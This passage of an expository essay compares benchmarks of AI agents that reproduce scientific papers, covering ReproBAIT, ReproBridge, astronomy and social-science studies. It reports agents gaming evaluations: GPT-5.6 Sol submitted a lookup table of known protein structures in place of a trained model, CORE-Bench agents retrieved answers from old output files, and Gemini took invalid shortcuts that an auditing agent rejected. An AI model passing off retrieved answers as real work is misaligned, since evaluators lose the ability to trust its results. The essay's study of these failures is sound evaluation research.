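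√(s₁²/3 + s₂²/3),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of three attempts. It is 1.9 points for Opus 5 but 5.7 for Kimi K3 and 8.7 for Qwen3.8, about as large as the gains themselves or larger. The average gain over the four agents is more secure, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 14 points. It is also mildly reassuring that all four means rose, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen.

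More attempts would solve this problem fairly cheaply. If attempts vary as much as they did here, about 23 attempts with each document would measure one agent's gain to within four points. An attempt at ProteinMPNN cost $19 on average, so the comparison would cost around $900. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found the same noise when two agents each made three attempts at reproducing 20 social-science papers. The overall conclusions were stable, but the paper advises caution about small differences between agents.

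In their text, Muthupandiyan and colleagues mostly report the best of each agent's three attempts. That suits their purpose, since someone who wanted the tool would keep the best version. It is less suitable for measuring a document, because it favors agents whose results vary widely. When only the best attempts count, Qwen3.8's gain falls from 8.8 to 3.8 points, while Kimi K3's rises from 4.9 to 8.4.

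The researchers also ran the original training code, unmodified, for 12 hours on the same hardware, and it reached a fidelity of 89. An agent that rebuilt the published method exactly would therefore probably score about 89 in that time. Opus 5 scored higher from the abstract alone because it found a way to train effectively in 12 hours, which the original paper had no reason to explain. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that the full text may even hurt an agent that too closely follows a procedure designed for a much larger budget.

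In a smaller test with three-hour attempts, the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 points when they moved from the simple ReAct scaffold to their developers' own. Kimi K3's score with the full paper fell from 71.9 to zero when it moved to Claude Code, probably because it had trouble with the tools. There was only one attempt per combination, but a fault like this could easily hide any benefit from the full text.

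### Why the other two tools say little about the text

| Mean fidelity | CMD, abstract | CMD, full paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6 | 100.7 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8 | 99.5 | 101.1 | 99.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 100.5 | 99.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The score for CMD is the percentage of generated molecules that are chemically valid. The published tool scored 97.5 per cent, so the highest possible fidelity is 100/97.5, or 102.6 per cent. Every agent was already close to that with the abstract alone, and even a perfect paper could have added only a point or two. All four agents did slightly worse with the paper, by 1.1 points on average. These losses are too small to matter in practice, but they are a reason not to read much into the direction of a difference, including the four gains out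 of four on ProteinMPNN.

Unfortunately, this task was easy. CMD's code has never been public, so this was the only case in which an agent could not have memorised the original program.

Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts to replicate RFdiffusion3. The original training code also scored zero after 12 hours, so the time limit alone could explain the failure, whether or not the paper leaves out something essential.

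The nonzero scores varied widely. Opus 5 scored 57.9, 1.1 and 0.0 with the abstract alone, and 7.4, 60.0 and 1.1 with the full paper. Qwen3.8's apparent gain of 16 points, twice its gain on ProteinMPNN, comes from one attempt that scored 54.7; the other two scored zero. Even Opus 5's two best attempts produced almost no shapes with a common structural feature that appears in 98 of 100 shapes from the released tool. The researchers counted none of the 24 attempts as a clear reproduction.

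### A lookup table instead of a model

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of around 100 for RFdiffusion3 are only an apparent exception. In all six attempts, the agent handed in a table of known protein structures instead of a trained model. When the grader requested new shapes, the program returned entries from the table, and between 86 and 98 per cent of its outputs were nearly identical to structures in a public database. The main score checked whether a protein could fold into each shape, which real proteins do. These attempts cost $4.58 each on average, compared with $54.28 for Opus 5.

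Muthupandiyan and colleagues noticed this because they also compared the outputs with known structures. A reader who saw only the main score would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced the most complex of the three tools from its abstract all three times. When the agents are given only the abstract, their average fidelity is 7 without GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and 31 with them.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found a related dependence on stored answers. Coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but their accuracy dropped sharply without that access.

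A working laser was good evidence that a laboratory had learned to build one, but a program that gives the right outputs may only be retrieving them, as some CORE-Bench agents did when they found the answers in old output files. A success rate can therefore be far off unless someone checks what the agent built. Anyone who checks only the outputs also has to anticipate the shortcut. Comparing the outputs with known structures exposed the shortcut in this case, but it would not have exposed a program that altered each stored structure enough to look new.

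### Looking for signs of memorisation

Memorisation is harder to detect than a lookup table. It means that the agent uses what it remembers of a paper or its code from training instead of the text it was given. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, so the agents may well have seen its paper, its code and later work based on both.

A model may be able to recall a paper from its title. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to recall papers given only their titles. The model recalled many published up to November 2025 but far fewer published later. ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 both appeared before that date, and ReproBAIT's abstract-only instructions for ProteinMPNN included the paper's title.

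Muthupandiyan and colleagues looked for memorisation in two ways. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check the record of each attempt for details of the original that the agent could not have found in the supplied material. They told the model to ignore standard choices and mentions of the tool's name, and it labelled the evidence of recall clear, suggestive or absent. They also measured how much of each agent's code exactly matched the original program, counting only matches of at least 25 consecutive tokens (the words and symbols that make up a program).

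The judge flagged 24 of the 72 attempts, seven of them as clear evidence. All seven were attempts at ProteinMPNN, which accounted for 17 of the 24 flags.

| ProteinMPNN | Flagged attempts, abstract | Flagged attempts, full paper | Matching code, abstract, per cent | Matching code, full paper, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
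| Kimi K3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The judge flagged more attempts with the full paper than without it, although an agent that has the paper has less need to remember it. The judge probably mistook some details from the paper for recollections. The code comparison avoids this problem but misses agents that remember an idea and write their own program.

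Neither test shows how much recall helped. Opus 5 copied the most when it had only the abstract, which is consistent with it using memory to fill in the missing text. But copying can't fully explain its fidelity of 101, because the original program reached only 89 in the same time. Opus 5 might have remembered improvements from later papers or worked them out itself. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82.1 from the abstract and showed no sign of recall in either test, but it may also have known the method. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call the evidence of memorisation moderate for ProteinMPNN and slight for the other two tools, and do not settle how memorisation affected the scores.

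Two studies in the social sciences used other tests. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) removed identifying details from papers' code and data, then asked a model for the title, authors, journal and year. The model got all four right for only 11.1 per cent of papers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a study's reference and main claim, but not its data, and asked for the effect size. It treated a close answer as a sign of possible contamination, and its overall results were largely robust. These tests are useful when the task is to obtain a published number. They would be less useful for ReproBAIT, because its instructions already identify the paper and the concern is whether the agent remembers the method.

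Comparing papers from before and after a model's training cutoff would be more informative. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* includes such a comparison, but with five papers on each side, it could detect only a large effect.

### Success without a description of the method

The ProteinMPNN abstract names the general type of neural network and reports the tool's accuracy, but it leaves out most of the method. Even Opus 5's worst attempt matched the released tool to within a point or so. That would make the abstract sufficient by Liu and colleagues' criterion, but most of the knowledge must have come from the agent's training and from what it learned by experimenting for 12 hours.

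Giving agents only the abstract provides a baseline that PaperBench lacks. The improvement over that baseline with the full paper is better evidence about the paper than the full-paper score, because if an agent would have succeeded with the abstract alone, its success doesn't show that the rest of the paper helped.

But the 8-point gain probably understates how much the ProteinMPNN paper contains, because the agents may already have remembered parts of it. If they did, someone new to the subject might gain much more from reading it.

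The knowledge may still have been codified outside the abstract. ProteinMPNN is widely used and other researchers have often reimplemented it, so an agent could have learned the method from many public sources. It is reasonable to call such a field well codified, since a newcomer can also read more than one paper. But the experiment would then measure the entire public record, as absorbed by a particular model, and would be weak evidence of what one paper or an abandoned agenda's own publications contain. A young alignment agenda may have only a handful of papers and no outside reimplementations to make up for their omissions.

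The reply also assumes that the agent learned the method from somewhere, but the agent might have worked it out itself. Wen and colleagues tested whether models could arrive at the central ideas of 87 papers published between May and September 2026. The model asked multiple-choice questions and assigned a probability to each possible answer. A second model that knew the paper's idea then chose the answers. An answer to which the first model had assigned a probability of one half counted as one bit of information, and an answer assigned one quarter counted as two. Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits to reach a paper's idea, about as much information as 70 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions provide. GLM 5.3 needed 102 bits to reach the idea and 1,147 to encode a summary of it word for word.

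An abstract can therefore easily contain enough information to point a strong agent towards a method it has never seen. Turning the idea into a working tool takes further skill, which Wen and colleagues didn't test. Repeating ReproBAIT with papers published after the agents' training data ends would show how well they do without having seen the paper in training. If they still succeeded from the abstract, they would have had to build on older literature or reinvent the method, and the new paper's full text could be credited only with whatever it added.

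## ReproBridge: how much better documentation narrows the gap between agents

ReproBAIT compared agents that had a full paper with agents that had only its abstract. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, November 2026), from researchers at Google and the University of Waterloo, gave agents more information than had been published. The researchers tried to find out how much of a success comes from the released material and how much from the agent. One agent worked out the missing details and wrote them down, and the researchers measured how much this helped other agents.

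### Results that people could reproduce

Wang and colleagues started with 742 Spotlight papers from ICML 2026, of which 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. They drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14 because of missing code or data, heavy computing needs or dependence on closed models. One of the 14 was about the safety alignment of language models. The remaining 36 papers supplied 1,463 tasks. Each task is to reproduce one number given in a main table for the paper's own method.

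Five people then independently tried to reproduce each number, starting from the same copy of the authors' code. They could use coding agents but had to check the scripts themselves. They weren't allowed to repeat a valid experiment just to get closer to the published number.

| Outcome of the human attempts | Tasks | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced, with little variation between people | 701 | 47.9 |
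| Reproduced, with more variation | 328 | 22.4 |
| Ran, but the results didn't match the paper | 183 | 12.5 |
| Couldn't run because of missing files, software conflicts or faulty code | 186 | 12.7 |
| Needed too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4 |

Only the 1,029 tasks in the first two rows went into the test of agents.

### When does a result match?

Training a neural network involves chance, so two correct runs rarely give exactly the same number. Wang and colleagues write the result of an attempt as

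Y = μ + D + ε.

Here Y is the number the agent obtains, and μ is the average the experiment would give over many faithful repetitions. D is the shift caused by departing from the specified experiment, such as by using the wrong learning rate. ε is random variation, which averages to zero. Better documentation can reduce D but not ε.

Nobody knows μ exactly, so the five human results serve to estimate it. An agent's number matches if it lies within

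x̄ ± max(2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄|),

where x̄ is the mean of the five results and s is their standard deviation. The first term gives a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which a sixth faithful run should fall 95 per cent of the time. The second ensures a tolerance of at least 1 per cent.

Suppose five people rerun the invented medical-imaging experiment and get accuracies of 84.2, 85.1, 84.6, 85.4 and 84.7 per cent, with a mean of 84.8 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The first term is 2.78 × 0.46 × 1.095, or about 1.4, and the second is 0.85. The larger term sets the width of the interval, which runs from 83.4 to 86.2. The published 85 per cent falls inside it, so the task is eligible.

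An agent that gets 84 per cent passes. An agent that runs only the old method and gets 80 fails, although that result would be better than average on PaperRepro's performance gap. An agent that gets 87 also fails, because a surprisingly good result suggests that it ran a different experiment.

### What went into the package

Claude Opus 5 built a package for each paper. It had the paper, the authors' code and the output of its own runs, but not the human results. Separate agent sessions reviewed its work. Each package has four parts:

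- **Repaired code**, including any programs that the authors hadn't released.
- **Environment setup**, which installs compatible software and fetches the data.
- **Launchers**, which are scripts that run a particular experiment and extract the number to report.
- **A guide**, which explains the settings, the calculations, the known problems and the changes to the code.

The purpose resembles that of Liu and colleagues' research package, but Opus 5 had no grading rubrics to draw on.

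The guides list 932 ambiguities, about 26 per paper. One paper didn't say how to combine four measured distances, so Sonnet 5 added them up and reported 60. The guide specified the mean, and a later attempt gave the correct 15. Other problems had little to do with description. One paper's code gave all 10,000 of its validation images the same label. Another paper's code included a new optimiser but not the program for testing it on GPT-2, and the package added over 6,000 lines of code.

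Four models then attempted every task in fresh sessions, once with the raw code and once with the package. They had 24 hours per paper and eight GPUs, and Wang and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation three times. Another agent, OpenAI's Codex, audited the results, and a matching number counted only if it found no proof that the agent being tested had copied the number, measured the wrong thing or otherwise skipped the experiment. Two people checked 818 of the outcomes and found that Codex had caught 31 of the 39 invalid ones and wrongly rejected four of the 779 valid ones.

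### Higher scores, closer together

| Success, per cent | Raw code | Package | Gain, points | Share of failures removed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 91.6 | 19.3 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5 | 93.3 | 16.8 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 5.5 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6 | 90.8 | 23.2 | 72 |
| Mean | 76.4 | 92.6 | 16.2 | |

The package helped every model, including the one that wrote it. The difference between the best and worst models fell from 21.6 to 3.9 points.

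Agents also spent an average of 19.7 per cent less on model usage with the package. Building the packages cost $5,026, or about $140 per paper, so Sonnet 5 would have to go through all 36 papers 13 times before the savings covered the cost. Gemini, which is much cheaper to run, would need about 77 rounds. The better argument for the package is that more reproductions succeed, and $140 is small compared with the cost of the original research.

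To find out which parts helped, Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 incomplete packages for 12 of the papers, covering 287 tasks. When they removed the code, the environment setup or the launchers, they also deleted any description of it so the agent couldn't rebuild it from the guide.

| Material given to Sonnet 5 | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Raw code | 73.9 |
| Opus 5's working folder from an ordinary attempt | 81.2 |
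| Full package | 93.0 |
| Package without the repaired code | 87.8 |
| Package without the environment setup | 88.5 |
| Package without the guide | 89.2 |
| Package without the launchers | 89.9 |

The working folder contained Opus 5's code, scripts and logs, but no results or guide. It still provided more than a third of the full package's benefit, so even untidy working files are worth passing on.

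Removing the guide lowered performance by 3.8 points, or 11 tasks. This probably understates the value of written explanation, because the parts overlap. For example, a launcher that averages five runs contains the same knowledge as a written instruction to average five runs. The ranking of the four parts is also uncertain, since the most and least useful differ by only six tasks in a single evaluation.

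### Does the gain measure what was missing?

These results suggest two signs of missing knowledge that could be used instead of the success rate. The first is how much an agent improves with fuller documentation. If it does just as well without the package, the original release was presumably sufficient. The second is the gap between agents' results. When a strong agent succeeds and a weak one fails with the same material, the strong one may be supplying knowledge that the material lacks. Both measures compare results on the same tasks, so they should depend less on how hard the experiments are than the success rate does.

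The gain measures how much work the authors left to the reader, so a large gain doesn't show that anything was missing from what they released. Five people had already reproduced all 1,029 tasks from the raw material, and Opus 5 wrote the packages from that same material. The guide could not include facts that only the authors knew, for example that they had removed forty mislabelled scans.

It could also have written down a wrong answer. A separate analysis by agents found 238 contradictions between the papers and their code, affecting 669 of the tasks. The packages were meant to follow the paper in such cases, but the authors might have said the code was right.

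The 434 tasks that people couldn't reproduce, 30 per cent of the original set, probably have the most serious gaps. If agents had failed all of these with or without the package, average success would have risen from 54 to 65 per cent, a gain of 11 points instead of 16.

ReproBridge includes no papers without code. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did include them in *RECLAIM*, which gave four agents 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers along with whatever the authors had released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on the papers with code, reproducing 41 per cent when the authors had also released data and trained models and 27 per cent when only the trained models were missing. On papers without code it reproduced 12 per cent, and the best agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15 per cent. These groups contain different papers, so the decline may not be entirely due to what the authors released. *RECLAIM*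 also tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so its rates are probably well below what the best agents can do.

Another problem is that the package does much more than describe the research. Wang and colleagues used agents to review why 813 attempts that failed in the first evaluation succeeded with the package. They attributed about 35 per cent of these recoveries to clearer settings, clearer reporting rules or launchers that linked experiments to results, and another third to repairs to the code, the software environment or access to the data. Only the first group is close to what people usually mean by documentation.

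About 27 per cent of the recoveries came from agents running the proper experiment instead of taking an invalid shortcut. This matters most for Gemini. With the raw code, its numbers matched on 869 tasks, more than Sonnet 5's 838, but Codex rejected 173 of Gemini's matches. With the package, 938 matched and Codex rejected only six. Fewer rejections account for 167 of Gemini's 236 additional successes. Poor documentation may partly explain the shortcuts, since an agent may take one when it can't find the right procedure, but Codex rejected only 43 of Opus 5's matches with the same documentation.

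The gain depends on the agent as much as the success rate does. The same packages added 23.2 points for Gemini and 5.5 for Opus 5. On CORE-Bench, similar packages raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 62 to 73 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95 per cent without a package, so perfect documentation could have added at most five points.

### Is a narrow spread a good sign?

The spread has a similar problem at the top of the scale. All four agents scored above 90 per cent with the package, so the spread had to be less than 10 points. If the package had removed 70 per cent of every agent's failures, the spread would have shrunk from 21.6 to 6.5 points without changing their relative failure rates. The observed spread of 3.9 points is a little lower, but individual scores varied by one to three points between evaluations. Comparing failure rates is more informative. Gemini failed three times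 as often as Opus 5 with the raw code and 1.7 times as often with the package, so the agents became more alike, but by less than the fall in the spread suggests.

Written guidance doesn't always narrow the gap between agents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, natural science and software engineering, with and without "Skills". These are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a general type of task. Skills raised average success from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, but the gap between the best and worst combinations grew from 35 to 47 percentage points.

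The spread widened because one weak model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4 points. Without it, the spread stays at about 33 points, so guidance helped a great deal but did not narrow the gap between agents. This may be because a general guide still leaves a lot to the agent, whereas a ReproBridge package includes scripts that run the particular experiment.

In *SkillsBench*, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li, Liu and colleagues think the gains were largest in areas that the models' training had covered poorly. If so, a large gain may mean only that the agent hadn't learned something that people wrote down long ago.

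The gain also depends on the quality of the guide. Compact Skills added 19.0 points, whereas comprehensive ones added 0.7, so a small gain may just mean that the guide was bad. When three agents wrote their own Skills before starting work, their scores fell by 8 to 12 points. Opus 5's packages may have worked better because it ran the experiments before writing the instructions.

A narrow spread can also mean that every agent fails. In *RECLAIM*, no agent reproduced more than 15 per cent of the papers without code, so the spread on those papers couldn't exceed 15 points, even though they came with the least released material. Readers therefore still need the success rate, which the spread was supposed to replace, to tell whether a narrow spread reflects high scores or low ones.

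Small differences between agents are also hard to measure. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on a 2014 study under five information conditions, from the research question alone to the full code and data. It reports that Codex did better whenever the information was incomplete, but that the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

### Can the gains rank research areas?

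Wang and colleagues give the number of successes for each paper in the first evaluation and assign each paper to one of eight areas. The figures below are based on the summed results of all four models. The last column is the difference between the best and worst models with the raw code.

| Area | Papers | Tasks | Raw code, per cent | Package, per cent | Gain, points | Spread, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
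| General machine learning and theory | 6 | 96 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 26.3 | 22.9 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 82 | 76.8 | 97.9 | 21.0 | 31.7 |
| Systems and optimisation | 6 | 251 | 77.9 | 98.9 | 21.0 | 28.3 |
| Trustworthy machine learning | 8 | 208 | 70.3 | 91.2 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Reinforcement learning and robotics | 3 | 53 | 79.2 | 98.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| Deep learning | 8 | 235 | 80.0 | 90.1 | 10.1 | 22.1 |
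| Applications | 2 | 67 | 87.3 | 97.0 | 9.7 | 16.4 |
| Probabilistic methods | 2 | 37 | 80.4 | 54.1 | −26.4 | 29.7 |

The gains by area range from 26 points to minus 26, but they are a poor basis for ranking the areas because both extremes depend heavily on single papers. The gain for general machine learning and theory falls from 26 to 14 points without its largest paper. Probabilistic methods has only two papers, and without one of them its loss of 26 points becomes a gain of 8.

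That paper describes a statistical sampling method, and the four models' combined successes fell from 64 to 19. In its attempt with the package, Opus 5 didn't have time for all the planned runs and completed only 55 of the 100 rounds for each setting. Some of its measurements also failed for numerical reasons. The negative gain therefore doesn't show that the paper documented its method unusually well.

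The two proposed measures also give conflicting results. Probabilistic methods has the lowest gain and the second-highest spread. Trustworthy machine learning, which includes interpretability and safety and so comes closest to alignment research, has a fairly high gain but the second-lowest spread. One privacy paper accounts for over 40 per cent of that area's additional successes.

The gain has a standard deviation of about 23 points across all 36 papers. Measuring the difference between two areas to within ten points would therefore take around 41 papers from each, but the largest areas here have eight. Adding tasks from the same papers would help much less, because one broken program or missing dataset can spoil all of a paper's results.

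## Astronomy, social science and simulation: can success rates be compared across fields?

*ReproBridge* gave no reliable ranking of research areas, although all its papers were about machine learning and every agent worked under the same conditions. Comparing machine learning with astronomy or psychology is harder still, because tests in different fields define success differently. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of astronomy papers from September 2026, avoids the need to define success by measuring how much a published result changes when a reader makes different reasonable choices about whatever the paper leaves open.

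### Twelve readings of one paper

The researchers set agents to reproduce thirteen astronomy papers from the journal Nature, all with public data and widely accepted conclusions. Two language models worked through each paper, an agent reconciled their notes, and a human expert reviewed the remaining problems. In eleven of the thirteen papers, a reader had to make at least one choice that the text didn't settle to reach the published number. One cosmology paper, for example, gives the number of simulated universes as 330 in the text, 1,000 in one part of a figure and 200 in another.

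Eleven of the thirteen astronomy papers left at least one choice unsettled. Suppose a typical analysis involves 20 choices and authors state each one clearly 90 per cent of the time. The chance of stating all 20 clearly is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 per cent, so 88 per cent of papers would have at least one gap. The astronomy result is therefore compatible with a literature that specifies nine choices in ten. It also can't be compared with the audit of machine-learning papers, which counted individual requirements rather than papers.

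The more informative part of the study concerns a fourteenth paper, published by Rix and colleagues in The Astrophysical Journal in 2022. It describes a population of very old stars around the centre of the Milky Way and reports how widely they spread out, about 2.70 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The agents always confirmed that the stars cluster around the centre, but they couldn't reliably get the number. The researchers traced the trouble to three choices:

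- Which stars to include (three options). The selection described in the paper gave the agents nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the authors had used between 18,000 and 20,000.
- Which part of the sky to use (two options). One can use all of it or leave out a band along the plane of the Galaxy.
- Whether to correct a known error in the distances (two options).

The Gaia satellite measures a star's parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds. Gaia's parallaxes are slightly too small, and Rix and colleagues give a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. This changes the distance of a star with a measured parallax of 1 milliarcsecond only from 1 to 0.98 kiloparsecs, but for a star near the Galactic centre with a measured parallax of 0.125, the distance falls from 8 kiloparsecs to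 1/0.145, or 6.9.

Three choices, with three, two and two options, give twelve combinations. The researchers fixed this list in advance and ran all of them. Every program worked, and the answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one combination, which used the correction and the whole sky, gave about 2.70.

Rix and colleagues mention the correction well before the calculation that depends on it, and the agents read the number and ran the calculation without connecting the two. An astronomer who works with Gaia data would probably have made the connection at once. This gap is closer to Collins's collective tacit knowledge than a missing learning rate is, because the agents lacked only the habit of using a number the paper had given them.

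### Measuring the spread

The twelve answers suggest a measure of how much a paper leaves unspecified. Let A be the set of readings that the text allows, y(a) the result of following reading a, and y₀ the published result. Then

spread = (largest y(a) − smallest y(a)) / y₀ = (3.53 − 2.16) / 2.70 = 0.51.

The choices the paper leaves open can change this result by about half its value. A paper that allowed only one reading would produce no spread in results.

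The spread's advantage over a success rate is that it doesn't require a pass mark. One of the twelve readings would pass if an answer had to be almost exactly 2.70, and all twelve would pass if it had to be within 31 per cent of that, but the spread is 0.51 either way. A missing detail also adds to the spread only if it affects the result, whereas an audit that counts missing details gives irrelevant and decisive ones equal weight.

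However, the measure depends on who lists the readings. Adding an option can widen the range but never narrow it, so a paper will look worse when a thorough investigator examines it than when a careless one does. Choices that nobody thinks of, such as the inductance of the laser's transformer, aren't counted. The measure also depends on who the reader is. If every competent astronomer would apply the parallax correction, they would rule out half of the twelve readings, and the true spread is probably smaller.

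A spread of zero can also hide a mistake, because every reader will follow a clear but wrong description to the same answer.

The evidence that Rix and colleagues used the one matching combination is weak. Twelve answers between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs are only 0.12 kiloparsecs apart on average, so one of them would probably have come close to any published figure in that range. Wang and colleagues make the same general point, that matching a number doesn't show that one has recovered the reasoning behind it. Their evidence comes from one quantity in one paper, and their manuscript has a placeholder where the names and settings of the language models should be.

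### Economics and political science without the code

Dividing by the published value works for a distance, but it would exaggerate differences when a study's effect is close to zero. In social science, a more natural unit of comparison is the standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026) uses it to test agents on 48 papers, 29 in economics and 19 in political science. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published results, had already confirmed that all 48 could be reproduced from the authors' code and data.

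1. A language model extracts a description of the methods from the paper, leaving out all results, and makes blank copies of the tables.
2. The agent receives the description, the blank tables and the data, but neither the paper nor the authors' code. It writes programs to fill in the tables.
3. An ordinary program compares each number with the original. For a regression coefficient, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another, it checks the sign and the size of the difference.
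4. A second agent tries to find the cause of each substantial difference.

Between 75 and 91 per cent of the coefficients had the same sign as the original, depending on the agent. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched the sign of 68 per cent. GPT-5.4 produced the best result in the OpenCode scaffold and the worst in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

The best agent got over 80 per cent of its coefficients within the original 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the published value), and the worst agent got more than half. These percentages exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best agent produced 86 per cent of all the coefficients, so roughly 70 per cent of the full set fell inside the interval.

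This standard is easier to meet when the original estimate is imprecise. If a paper reports a coefficient of 10 with a standard error of 4, any answer between about 2 and 18 passes. The researchers also graded whole tables, and an A required most numbers to be within 2 per cent of the original. The best agents earned an A on only about a quarter of the tables.

### Was it the paper or the agent?

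To trace a failure, the second agent found where the reproducing agent's code diverged from the authors' code. It then checked whether the mistake came from the paper, the extracted description, the data files or the reproducing agent. It blamed the paper most often, for being incomplete or not matching the authors' code, and the reproducing agent second most often.

In one case, the data coded Democrats as 200, but this wasn't in the text. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed correctly. The agents lacked a codebook, the document in which social scientists list such codes.

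These verdicts are much less certain than the scores. Human reviewers checked 53 of the differences and agreed that 49 were meaningful. They confirmed the stated cause in 33 of those 49, rejected it in six and were unsure about ten. When two people judged the same 27 cases, they agreed on the cause only 48 per cent of the time. The verdicts also varied by model. On a matched set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 33 per cent to the reproducing agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45 per cent.

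A better judge would solve only part of the problem, because a detail missing from a paper shows up only when an agent guesses it wrong. Stronger agents guess right more often, so the number of failures blamed on a field's papers depends on the agent, just as the success rate does.

In the same experiment, agents reproduced political science papers more accurately than economics papers, but the researchers warn against attributing this to the disciplines themselves, because the sample wasn't random. Another possible explanation is that the economics papers involved longer analyses. In the researchers' list, all 13 papers that used only the programming language R are in political science, while most of the economics papers used Stata. The R programs averaged 1,881 lines and the Stata programs 8,042.

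### The same runs at 24, 50 or 80 per cent

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* shows how much the success rate depends on the pass mark. Claude Opus 4.7 received a dataset, a published claim and the paper, and estimated the effect size. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, averaged five runs per study, and obtained usable estimates for 169 of the 180 studies.

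| What the agent received | Within 0.05 of the original, per cent | Within 0.20, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24 | 50 |
| Paper without its methods section | 24 | 52 |
| Abstract only | 22 | 46 |

When given the full paper, the agent also reached the original qualitative conclusion in 80 per cent of studies. A reader could therefore describe the same runs as 24, 50 or 80 per cent successful.

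Removing the methods section made no detectable difference, but this does not show that methods sections in these fields are useless. The agent always had the claim and the data, which may often be enough to suggest a standard analysis. For some studies, the original data were unavailable, so the agent analysed data that other researchers had collected later, and no description of the original method can guarantee the original number from new data.

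For 82 of the studies, other researchers had already reanalysed the data by hand. The agent came within 0.05 of the published effect in 40 per cent of these, compared with 28 per cent for the researchers. The researchers were free to choose their own methods while the agent was following the paper, so the difference doesn't show that the agent is a better analyst.

The agent's five estimates tended to vary widely for the studies on which people also disagreed. Repeated runs might therefore be an easy way to estimate the spread across readings. But their results can differ because of plain mistakes as well as open choices. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, between 25 and 32 per cent of coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors when the same agent repeated the same task. The astronomers avoided most of this problem by writing out the twelve readings before running them.

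### Four success rates from one journal

Two projects on the journal *Psychological Science* show how much the starting material matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* is a preregistered test, meaning the researchers published their plan in advance. It used 16 papers from 2025 that had passed the journal's own reproducibility check by human reviewers. The agents had to reproduce 762 results, and a result counted as reproduced only if every number in it matched.

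| Results reproduced, per cent | Paper and data | Paper, data and authors' code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.5 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.3 | 69.9 |

Having the code raised the agents' success rate by about 30 points. Part of this gain must come from information missing from the papers, but the agents also had less to write and fewer chances to make a mistake. Even with the code, they failed to reproduce more than a quarter of the results in papers that had passed the human check. The researchers are withholding their breakdown of the causes until two human reviewers have finished checking it.

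The ranking of the two agents depends on how strict the scoring rule is. Under a stricter rule, GPT-5.5's score with the code falls from 73.3 to 57.4 per cent, while Claude's hardly changes. For about 55 per cent of the numbers, the stricter rule required more precision than the paper printed. Scores for individual papers, averaged over both agents and both conditions, ranged from 30 to 87 per cent. With this much variation within one journal, a sample of 16 papers can give only a rough figure for psychology.

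*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on a larger effort by people to reproduce papers from the same journal. Independent teams made 67 attempts, covering 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, and could use any code the original authors had shared.

| Outcome, per cent | Starting from the final dataset | Starting from the raw data |
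|---|---|---|
| Fully reproduced | 58.2 | 28.4 |
| Partly reproduced | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Not reproduced | 9.0 | 37.3 |

The authors produce the final dataset by cleaning the raw data, excluding some participants and calculating new variables. Reconstructing these steps was harder than rerunning the analysis, and the success rate fell by half.

Much of the fall comes from missing files. The final data were fully available in 50 of the 67 cases and the raw data in only 31. If full reproduction requires full data, the teams succeeded in 39 of the 50 cases where it was possible from the final data (78 per cent) and in 19 of the 31 where it was possible from the raw data (61 per cent). An unshared file is a serious obstacle, but it differs from unwritten knowledge, and the authors may need only a few minutes to upload it.

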